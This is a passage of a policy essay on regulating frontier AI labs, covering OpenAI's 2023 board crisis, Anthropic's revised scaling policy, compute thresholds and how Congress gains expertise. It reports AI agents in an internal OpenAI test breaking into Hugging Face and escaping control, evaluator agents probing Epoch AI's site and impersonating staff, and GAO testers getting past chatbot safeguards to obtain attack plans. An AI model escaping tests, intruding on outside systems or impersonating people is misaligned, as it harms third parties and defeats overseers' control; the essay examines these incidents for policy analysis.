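Six months later, the two former directors made the fullest public case for the argument in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They recall joining the board in the hope that OpenAI's structure could serve as a model for others. They came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building regulatory frameworks at once. They treat OpenAI as a test of self-governance in general, and argue that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, where a nonprofit with a public mission stayed in charge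 of the business.

In 2024 the first premise rested largely on what future models might do. It has better support now, because OpenAI's agents broke into a company that was not part of the test they were taking.

The second premise fits OpenAI better than most labs. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Anthropic's trust is the nearest equivalent at another lab. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, and Meta develops its models itself. At those two, the main control meant to protect outsiders is the safety framework. Their boards cannot fail in the way OpenAI's did because they were not given the same task, so the case for regulating them has to start from how little self-governance they have.

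Toner and McCauley's argument is weakest at its third premise. OpenAI's structure was unusual but not necessarily strong. Another lab could make its directors less dependent on the chief executive for information, and perhaps give its staff less to lose if the chief executive left. No public dispute has yet put Anthropic's trust under comparable pressure, so OpenAI's failure is good evidence against its own design but weaker evidence against lab governance structures in general.

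### The possibility that the board simply blundered

A simpler reading of November 2023 is that four directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors one sentence of explanation, and a campaign to reinstate him gained strength in what *Helen Toner* (Perrigo, 2024) calls an information vacuum. On this reading, OpenAI needed more competent directors, and the episode is not a case for legislation.

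Taylor and Summers gave this reading some support by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the decision. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that they were attacking a position nobody held. He pointed out that the old board had never claimed an immediate safety problem and that its stated complaint was about Altman's candour.

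Marcus is right about what the board said, but the directors still handled the dismissal badly. A full explanation might have kept some employees from signing the letter that threatened mass resignation, but it would not have changed Microsoft's offer of jobs or the employees' financial interest in keeping the company intact. The directors therefore seem to have made a serious mistake in an already weak position, and a lawmaker cannot tell from one case how much the mistake and the weak position each contributed to the outcome.

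*OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that OpenAI's new board rejected its predecessors' account of events but agreed with them that AI needs effective regulation. Such general agreement commits a company to very little. Toner told Perrigo a few months later that most companies still claimed to welcome regulation, but that industry lobbyists had become more active against it as the proposals became concrete. She did not endorse any particular bill, but hoped that governments would try different laws and adjust them based on what worked.

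### Regulating products or companies

One Democratic congressional aide saw no reason to change course because of Altman's dismissal. The aide told Axios that congressional staff write policy about companies' products, not about "the shake-up of the leadership", and that another company would soon replace OpenAI as the public face of AI.

The aide had a point, since Congress learned nothing new from the dismissal about what any model could do. A law written around the personalities at one company would also soon be outdated. But a rule that covers only products misses much of what labs do, as Groza argues in Verfassungsblog.

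The Hugging Face breach supports her argument, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test. A law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered it. Lawmakers can keep the aide's principle, still without considering who the chief executive is, if they extend it from the products a lab sells to the models it trains and uses internally.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

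The November 2023 episode is a single, confused case. Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026 is a cleaner test of voluntary commitments because it happened without a boardroom crisis.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

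Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it believes the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to keep to them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances.

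Anthropic (2026) said its old approach had three problems. One was that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

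Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped governments would act once they saw dangerous capabilities, but they had moved slowly and come to put competitiveness and growth first.

Some safeguards that more capable models would need were probably more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

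These reasons stemmed from a worry about competition. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That comes close to conceding the third premise. Anthropic concluded that a promise to stop could harm one company too much if its rivals had not made the same promise. According to the policy, the situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would have kept it. No law prevented this. SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, but labs write their own frameworks under that law, and Anthropic also uses a separate compliance document to meet such requirements. Anthropic had revised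 the policy four more times by 8 July.

Still, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic says it was able to introduce the safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". Together with the dropped pledge, this suggests that voluntary commitments can work while a lab can meet them at reasonable cost, but become unreliable when keeping them would require the lab to fall behind.

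A company that loosens a promise has an interest in blaming its rivals, so Anthropic's explanation deserves some suspicion. But Anthropic also thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the argument is good enough. That arrangement would bind Anthropic too.

Ambiguous thresholds are a problem for legislators too. If Anthropic cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a line, a regulator is unlikely to find it easier, and a law that ordered a pause at a given capability would face the same difficulty. A statute can still settle who decides when the evidence is unclear, and whether the lab must then assume the model has crossed the line. Because a statute cannot bind a developer in another country, Anthropic also asks governments to harmonise their rules.

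### Whether existing law is enough

If charity, company and competition law already protected outsiders, the fourth premise would be false and a new statute would add little. OpenAI's conversion is the best evidence that these laws do protect them.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and she coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Not For Private Gain points out that the plan OpenAI published that December gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety or security. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

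Before the final settlement, the nonprofit's safety committee could already halt a release, so the states preserved a control that OpenAI might otherwise have weakened. They also obtained terms that help them monitor the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The company must report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and most of its directors must be independent of management. If OpenAI proposes a change of control or mission, California can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

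Delaware also gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI appears to have met that condition with Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

Groza calls the two states' requirements "minimal", which seems unfair given how much of the December 2024 plan they reversed. The states won these changes without a new statute, but only from the one lab over which charity law gave them power. The memorandum records that Bonta relied solely on information and representations from OpenAI. Members of Congress who investigated the company had much the same problem. The agreement did not prevent the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face breach less than nine months later.

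Elon Musk's lawsuit tested charity law in another way. Musk, a co-founder, gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had used a charity for private gain. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he controlled it.

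The trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

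The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors, but it shows how hard such a promise is to enforce when a company abandons it gradually. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury decided that any harm to him occurred before those dates. By that finding, his time to sue had run out before OpenAI published its plan for a full conversion.

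A victory for Musk would not have settled much about safety either. The judge had said the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and the dispute concerned what OpenAI owed its donors. Musk also owned a competing lab, which made him an awkward representative of the public.

Company law offers outsiders even less. The directors of a public benefit corporation have loose duties that only shareholders can enforce. Basis Point Insight's opinion article *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* therefore concludes that the form cannot provide guardrails for AI development without reform.

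Competition law might have mattered if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft in November 2023. Steve Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that the move would have amounted to a takeover of a company in which Microsoft held only a minority stake. Regulators could have challenged it as one. But competition law exists to keep companies competing, and competition was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. An agreement between labs to slow down might even attract competition authorities' attention.

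In November 2023 the fourth premise was close to true for frontier models as a group. It has weakened since, because California, New York and the EU have passed laws that cover these models. Members of Congress now have to ask whether those laws leave a gap that matters, which is harder to answer than whether any law exists.

### Whether regulation would protect the largest labs

Some people in Washington suspected that large companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. Altman had called on Congress to regulate the industry, and the proposals under discussion included licences for developers. Critics told Axios that licensing would entrench the biggest companies because startups could not afford to comply. Some congressional offices also thought that Altman's warnings about AGI distracted from more immediate problems, such as algorithmic discrimination and AI's effects on jobs. That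 complaint is a reason to legislate on those problems as well, but it does not show that frontier models are safe.

Shortly before his dismissal, Altman said on the podcast Hard Fork that he wanted rules for the most capable models and none for the rest of the industry, and admitted that this was "a hard message to get across". A threshold based on computing power roughly does this, because a startup that trains small models never reaches it. It is less help to a new company that wants to build a frontier model and compete directly with OpenAI.

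How much a law favours large companies over newcomers depends on the type of law. A licensing requirement lets the government keep a newcomer out altogether, and a large company with experienced lawyers will find it easier to get a licence. A duty to report accidents or not retaliate against whistleblowers costs a small company much less. The risk of favouring large companies is therefore a good reason to be wary of licensing but a poor reason to reject disclosure rules.

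A company's stated support for regulation says little about whether the company would benefit from it. According to GZERO Media's interview with Schaake, Altman encouraged Congress to regulate AI and threatened to leave the EU over the AI Act in the same week. Failing to legislate can also favour large companies. In November 2023, when no frontier-model statute was in force, Microsoft came within days of absorbing most of the staff of its partner, OpenAI.

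### Which failures support which laws

OpenAI's exit agreements give lawmakers a straightforward reason to protect whistleblowers. A lawmaker does not need to know how dangerous a model is to conclude that staff who believe it is dangerous should be free to tell the authorities. Such a law would have limited effect, because it does not oblige anyone to act on what staff report.

When a lab drops a commitment because its rivals have not made the same one, the natural remedy is a minimum standard that applies to every lab. A duty to publish a safety framework does not set such a standard, because a lab can comply by publishing a weaker framework. Outsiders could learn from an independent audit whether a lab is keeping its remaining promises, but the audit would not stop the lab from withdrawing them.

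An episode in which a lab loses control of a system supports incident reporting if the lab was slow to tell anyone, and audits or security standards if a safeguard failed. It may also support giving a public official the power to suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. Such an order would suit a danger that lasts for days or recurs. It would probably have come too late on 20 September 2026, when a training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. A rule requiring an automatic stop would have been more useful in that case.

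A board's failure to control management does not, by itself, support any of these laws. In November 2023 nobody had established that a model was unsafe or that OpenAI had hidden an accident, so a duty to report accidents would have changed nothing. The failure supports, at most, changes to how companies are run, such as the regulator-appointed observers that Groza suggests. An observer might have told the directors things that Altman had not, but could not have stopped more than 700 employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft. If both companies had been under the same safety rules, moving would not have freed the employees from those rules, but there is no proof that they wanted to escape them.

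## Getting the technical understanding a bill needs

Once lawmakers decide that an episode calls for a law, the drafters have to take terms that are clear enough in a speech, such as "frontier model", "incident" and "shut down", and write definitions that a company can apply and a court can enforce.

### What a drafter has to know

A bill on frontier models has to identify the models it covers. It also has to say what labs must test for, which is difficult if nobody has a reliable test.

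Idaho's legislature had this problem in 2019 with much simpler software. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe a bill on the programs that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the programs were free of bias. Legislators disagreed about whether bias was a problem and whether anyone could check for it, so the sponsor dropped the requirement. The legislature then unanimously passed a version that only opened the programs' documents to the public. Drafters of frontier-model bills are similarly tempted to require only disclosure, because making a lab publish its test results is much easier than deciding what counts as a pass.

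A bill can also define an incident badly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an event counts under the bill only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) The exception is reasonable because labs provoke bad behaviour all the time, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm the authorities. But the Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill may therefore not cover the event that prompted it. Its sponsors could fix this by ending the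 exception as soon as a model reaches a computer outside the test.

A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, although customers who rely on it will lose access. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep running copies. An agent that has broken into other computers may also have left programs there that keep running after it is shut down. Lieu and Moran's bill would sensibly require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, but they would still be unable to stop copies outside their control.

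An audit order can establish whether a lab ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether the safeguards were switched on, but it cannot prove that a model is safe. If auditors fail to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, the model may be incapable of it, or they may not have found the right method.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

California's SB 53 and several other measures define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

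training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. That is a little over a third of the California threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with a model of the same size.

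If an advanced AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $140 million.

California adds a revenue test. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that a company over both the revenue and compute thresholds is a "large frontier developer" and has all the duties, while one over only the compute threshold has fewer. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the compute threshold and has none, however high its revenue.

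Choosing a compute threshold requires some knowledge of how capable models are at different scales, while choosing a revenue threshold mostly means deciding which companies should bear the cost. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' objections, according to the California State Assembly.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. It had numerical estimates for most of them, and only two of those estimates exceeded 10²⁶, California's threshold.

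| Model | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | No |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | No, but uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Probably |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | Yes |
| o3 | No estimate | Speculative | Unknown |

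These are outsiders' estimates, because most labs do not publish the figures. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. A regulator could ask the lab, but would have trouble checking the answer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no compute-based regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

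### How a better model can use less compute

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that more capable models take more computation to train. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

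Labs train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the lab improves the model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until late 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to teach models to reason through problems at length, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that a lab using these methods could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

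In its illustration, a lab that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. If the more expensive model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and compute fell in proportion to cost, the equally capable cheaper model would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold.

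OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data. Epoch AI thinks competition pushed the company to release a smaller model sooner. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But a law still has to work when a newer model uses less compute than its predecessor.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain whether GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fell on opposite sides of 10²⁶. But any compute threshold set between their true figures would have covered GPT-4.5, the older and weaker model, and missed GPT-5. The revenue test would not have helped, because the law applies only to companies with a model over the compute threshold, even if they have billions in revenue.

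Compute spent after training causes a similar problem. A model can use more compute during use, called inference, by working on a question for longer or by trying many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that relies heavily on inference. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing models.

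Better drafting can close some of these gaps. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and later modifications, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. Other cases are harder to settle. Epoch AI raises, but doesn't answer, the question of whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

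A compute threshold still has one large advantage over a test of what a model can do, because the developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts. A law can therefore require an audit or risk assessment before the run, when there is no finished model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the few companies capable of frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, so regulators would have few to check.

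That advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would then cover many models that are no longer at the frontier while still missing capable ones trained efficiently. Compute therefore works better as a first screen than as a complete definition, and any statute that sets a figure needs a way to update it.

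### Learning from the labs

Labs know the most about their own models, and in 2023 Congress learned a good deal from OpenAI's Sam Altman. He testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May, and senators praised him for asking them to regulate his industry. Axios reported that he had made a largely positive impression on lawmakers and their staff, but that his views fitted OpenAI's business interests. In November, the month the board dismissed him, OpenAI hired the law firm DLA Piper to lobby for it.

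Axios wrote that Altman's dismissal reminded lawmakers not to let one person shape their understanding of AI. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought Congress would hear the same statements from Altman differently if he worked for Microsoft. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so Conner's prediction was never tested. Congress would have had much the same problem without the dismissal, because the best-known person teaching it about AI ran one of the companies it was considering regulating.

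The Senate had already begun to hear from more people through nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held between September and December 2023. Altman and other technology executives attended the first, and the forums also included academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The public could not attend, which may have made discussion franker but left outsiders unable to check what senators had been told. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024 and left committees to write bills.

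Lawmakers still get some of their technical understanding from AI labs. In May 2026 Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes it as one of the first such demonstrations for Congress. A demonstration can teach a lawmaker more than a briefing paper, but the company decides what to show. The next month, the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing with a wider range of witnesses, including Google, the industry body Frontier Model Forum and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

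### Congress's own advisers

From 1972, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists and engineers to study technical questions for committees under a board split equally between the parties. The new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995 as part of a wider cut to Congress's own spending. Its detailed studies often took more than a year, so it might have struggled to keep up with AI. But it could have given members a shared explanation of topics such as how training compute relates to capability before anyone wrote a bill.

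The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions confidentially and explains policy options without recommending one. It can help a drafter compare definitions, but it does not test AI models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, can test AI systems. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two systems to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards on all four systems responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but that the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12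 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to produce attack plans that GAO judged largely viable.

GAO did not need the companies' permission because it tested products that anyone could use, but this also meant it could not have examined the unreleased model that OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the systems. The report was not public until 18 November, by which time the companies could have changed their safeguards. The test is useful to legislators because it shows that determined users could get past the safeguards, but it does not show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

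### Government testers and outside evaluators

The government needs access from the labs to examine models before release. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute for this purpose and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials may learn a lot this way, but only about models that labs choose to submit.

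Government testers also need staff who could earn far more at an AI lab. One Republican bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would create a pilot programme to bring specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies into the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Borrowing staff is quicker than training them, but those from companies may bring their employers' assumptions or expect to return.

Outside evaluators such as METR have the technical skills, and many have spent years studying dangers that legislators are only starting to consider. But they usually depend on the lab for access, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that they also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was promoting his own bill for mandatory reviews, but he is right that a private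 group can't test for some national security risks without classified information.

Evaluators can also cause incidents. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A reporting duty that applies only to frontier developers might not cover an evaluator whose test causes an incident, so the drafter needs to know who runs the tests as well as who builds the models.

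TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service recruit technical experts and pay them to work in congressional offices as fellows. A fellow can read a draft bill and spot an exception broad enough to defeat the rule, which few overworked staff have time to do. Critics worry about the influence of the fellowships' funders. Horizon has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. A fellow's advice may still be good, but the office should know where the fellow's salary comes from.

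### Members who know the subject

A few members of Congress need less help. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist. Obernolte and Lieu led the House's 24-member AI task force in the previous Congress.

Other members can learn from them without taking a course. Christian Fong, a political scientist, studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session and so gained expertise while little else in Congress changed. The colleagues who usually cosponsored such a member's bills voted with the member about four more times over a session on the committee's subjects, he told the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this resolved a fair share of their remaining disagreements. His result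 suggests that legislators can vote sensibly on a subject they barely understand if they know whom to trust, although they may follow a colleague who is wrong.

In November 2026, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could spread expertise in this way. The three are co-chairs, and the 26 other founding members include Obernolte, Lieu and Foster (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable because the White House opposes regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

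The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members and staff after serious incidents. It will also put offices in touch with outside experts and let members outside the relevant committees contribute to bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

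If the caucus had existed in July, Lieu and Moran might have learned from a briefing, before they wrote their exception for testing, that the Hugging Face breach began in a test. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, and in the first days after an incident, the people best able to explain it will usually work for the company that caused it. The caucus will therefore need independent experts who can question that company's account.

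### Whether briefings change what legislators do

Better advice helps only if legislators use it. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature in 2015. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each of about 75 legislators. Each received short research reports and about 15 minutes of discussion. This random assignment let him separate the effect of the briefing from a legislator's existing interest in the subject.

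*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) found that briefings increased cosponsorship by 60% over its usual rate. The absolute effect was modest, at about one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. One briefing criticised a bill for a drafting flaw, and the legislators who received it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. That is encouraging for anyone trying to correct a badly written definition.

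Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and combined the results to measure whether the information spread. He told the Niskanen Center that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed were affected about 60% as much as the person briefed.

The experiment is close to what the new AI caucus plans to do, but it covered veterans' bills, which are popular and cause little conflict between the parties. Zelizer expects colleagues to have much less influence on contested subjects. Even on veterans' bills, the briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree, which increased polarisation. A popular proposal to extend scholarships for students in military training failed because it cost money.

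*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a larger experiment, this one about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, and others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. Each of the three types of email had two versions, one stressing economic competition and the other ethics.

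Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages also did as well as economic ones. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that have the least access to information, and so need it most, are harder to reach.

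"Engagement" in this study meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The experiment therefore shows what attracts an office's attention, but not whether anyone there understood AI better or wrote a better bill. Sending a story may be a reasonable way to get a legislator to open an email, but a story about a wrongful arrest will not help them define a frontier model.

Surveys show that many legislators want to act on AI before settling on a method. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded (about 2%), and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

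Republicans and Democrats differed more on whom to take advice from. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. Both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and competitiveness, so academics are a promising source of advice for a bipartisan bill. The survey had few respondents, and all of them answered before ChatGPT appeared, so the exact percentages matter less than these broad differences.

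Forty members of Ohio's General Assembly answered a newer, anonymous survey on 2 March 2026, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether the state government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% preferred the states, while Republicans favoured the states by 40% to 28%. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which each Democrat accounts for nearly seven points. A legislator may also understand a question well and still be undecided.

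All these studies concern state legislators. Congressional offices have more staff and receive far more attention from lobbyists, so a short briefing might have less effect there.

### Leaving the details to an agency

Legislators regulate aircraft without knowing how to design a wing. Congress made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for flight safety and let the agency's engineers write the standards. The Food and Drug Administration likewise decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Under this model, Congress would choose an AI law's purpose, the regulator's powers and the penalties, and an agency would set the compute threshold and the tests.

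Delegating technical decisions to an agency is a good answer to the claim that lawmakers know too little about AI to regulate it. But delegation works best when the agency has a reliable way to test safety and enough independent experts. Drug regulators can require clinical trials, but AI regulators have no equally established way to show that a frontier model is safe. Even the FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency could come to depend on the labs in the same way.

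The Supreme Court has also changed how Congress must delegate. Under a 1984 ruling, *Chevron*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

Suppose Congress required labs to report "serious incidents" without defining the term, and an agency decided that the term covered escapes during internal tests. Under *Chevron*, a lab that challenged the agency would probably have lost if the agency's interpretation was reasonable. Now the court would choose the interpretation it thought best, which might be the lab's.

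Congress can still delegate after *Loper Bright*. If a statute expressly authorises an agency to define "serious incident", a court must respect that choice and check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. The same approach would work for a compute threshold. A bill could start with 10²⁶ operations and let the Commerce Department change the figure, or add a test based on capabilities or inference, after considering evidence the bill specifies. The drafter would only need to recognise that the definition will go out of date and say who may change it, without predicting how the next model will be trained.

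A bill needs especially clear wording when it grants powers with large economic effects. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. If an agency relied on a vague duty to "ensure safety" to order a lab to shut down its main product, it would risk a lawsuit.

In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's AI capacity and expertise. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general keep its definitions up to date by regulation. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but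 only the legislature can make them.

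## Remedies that became law in the European Union and the US states

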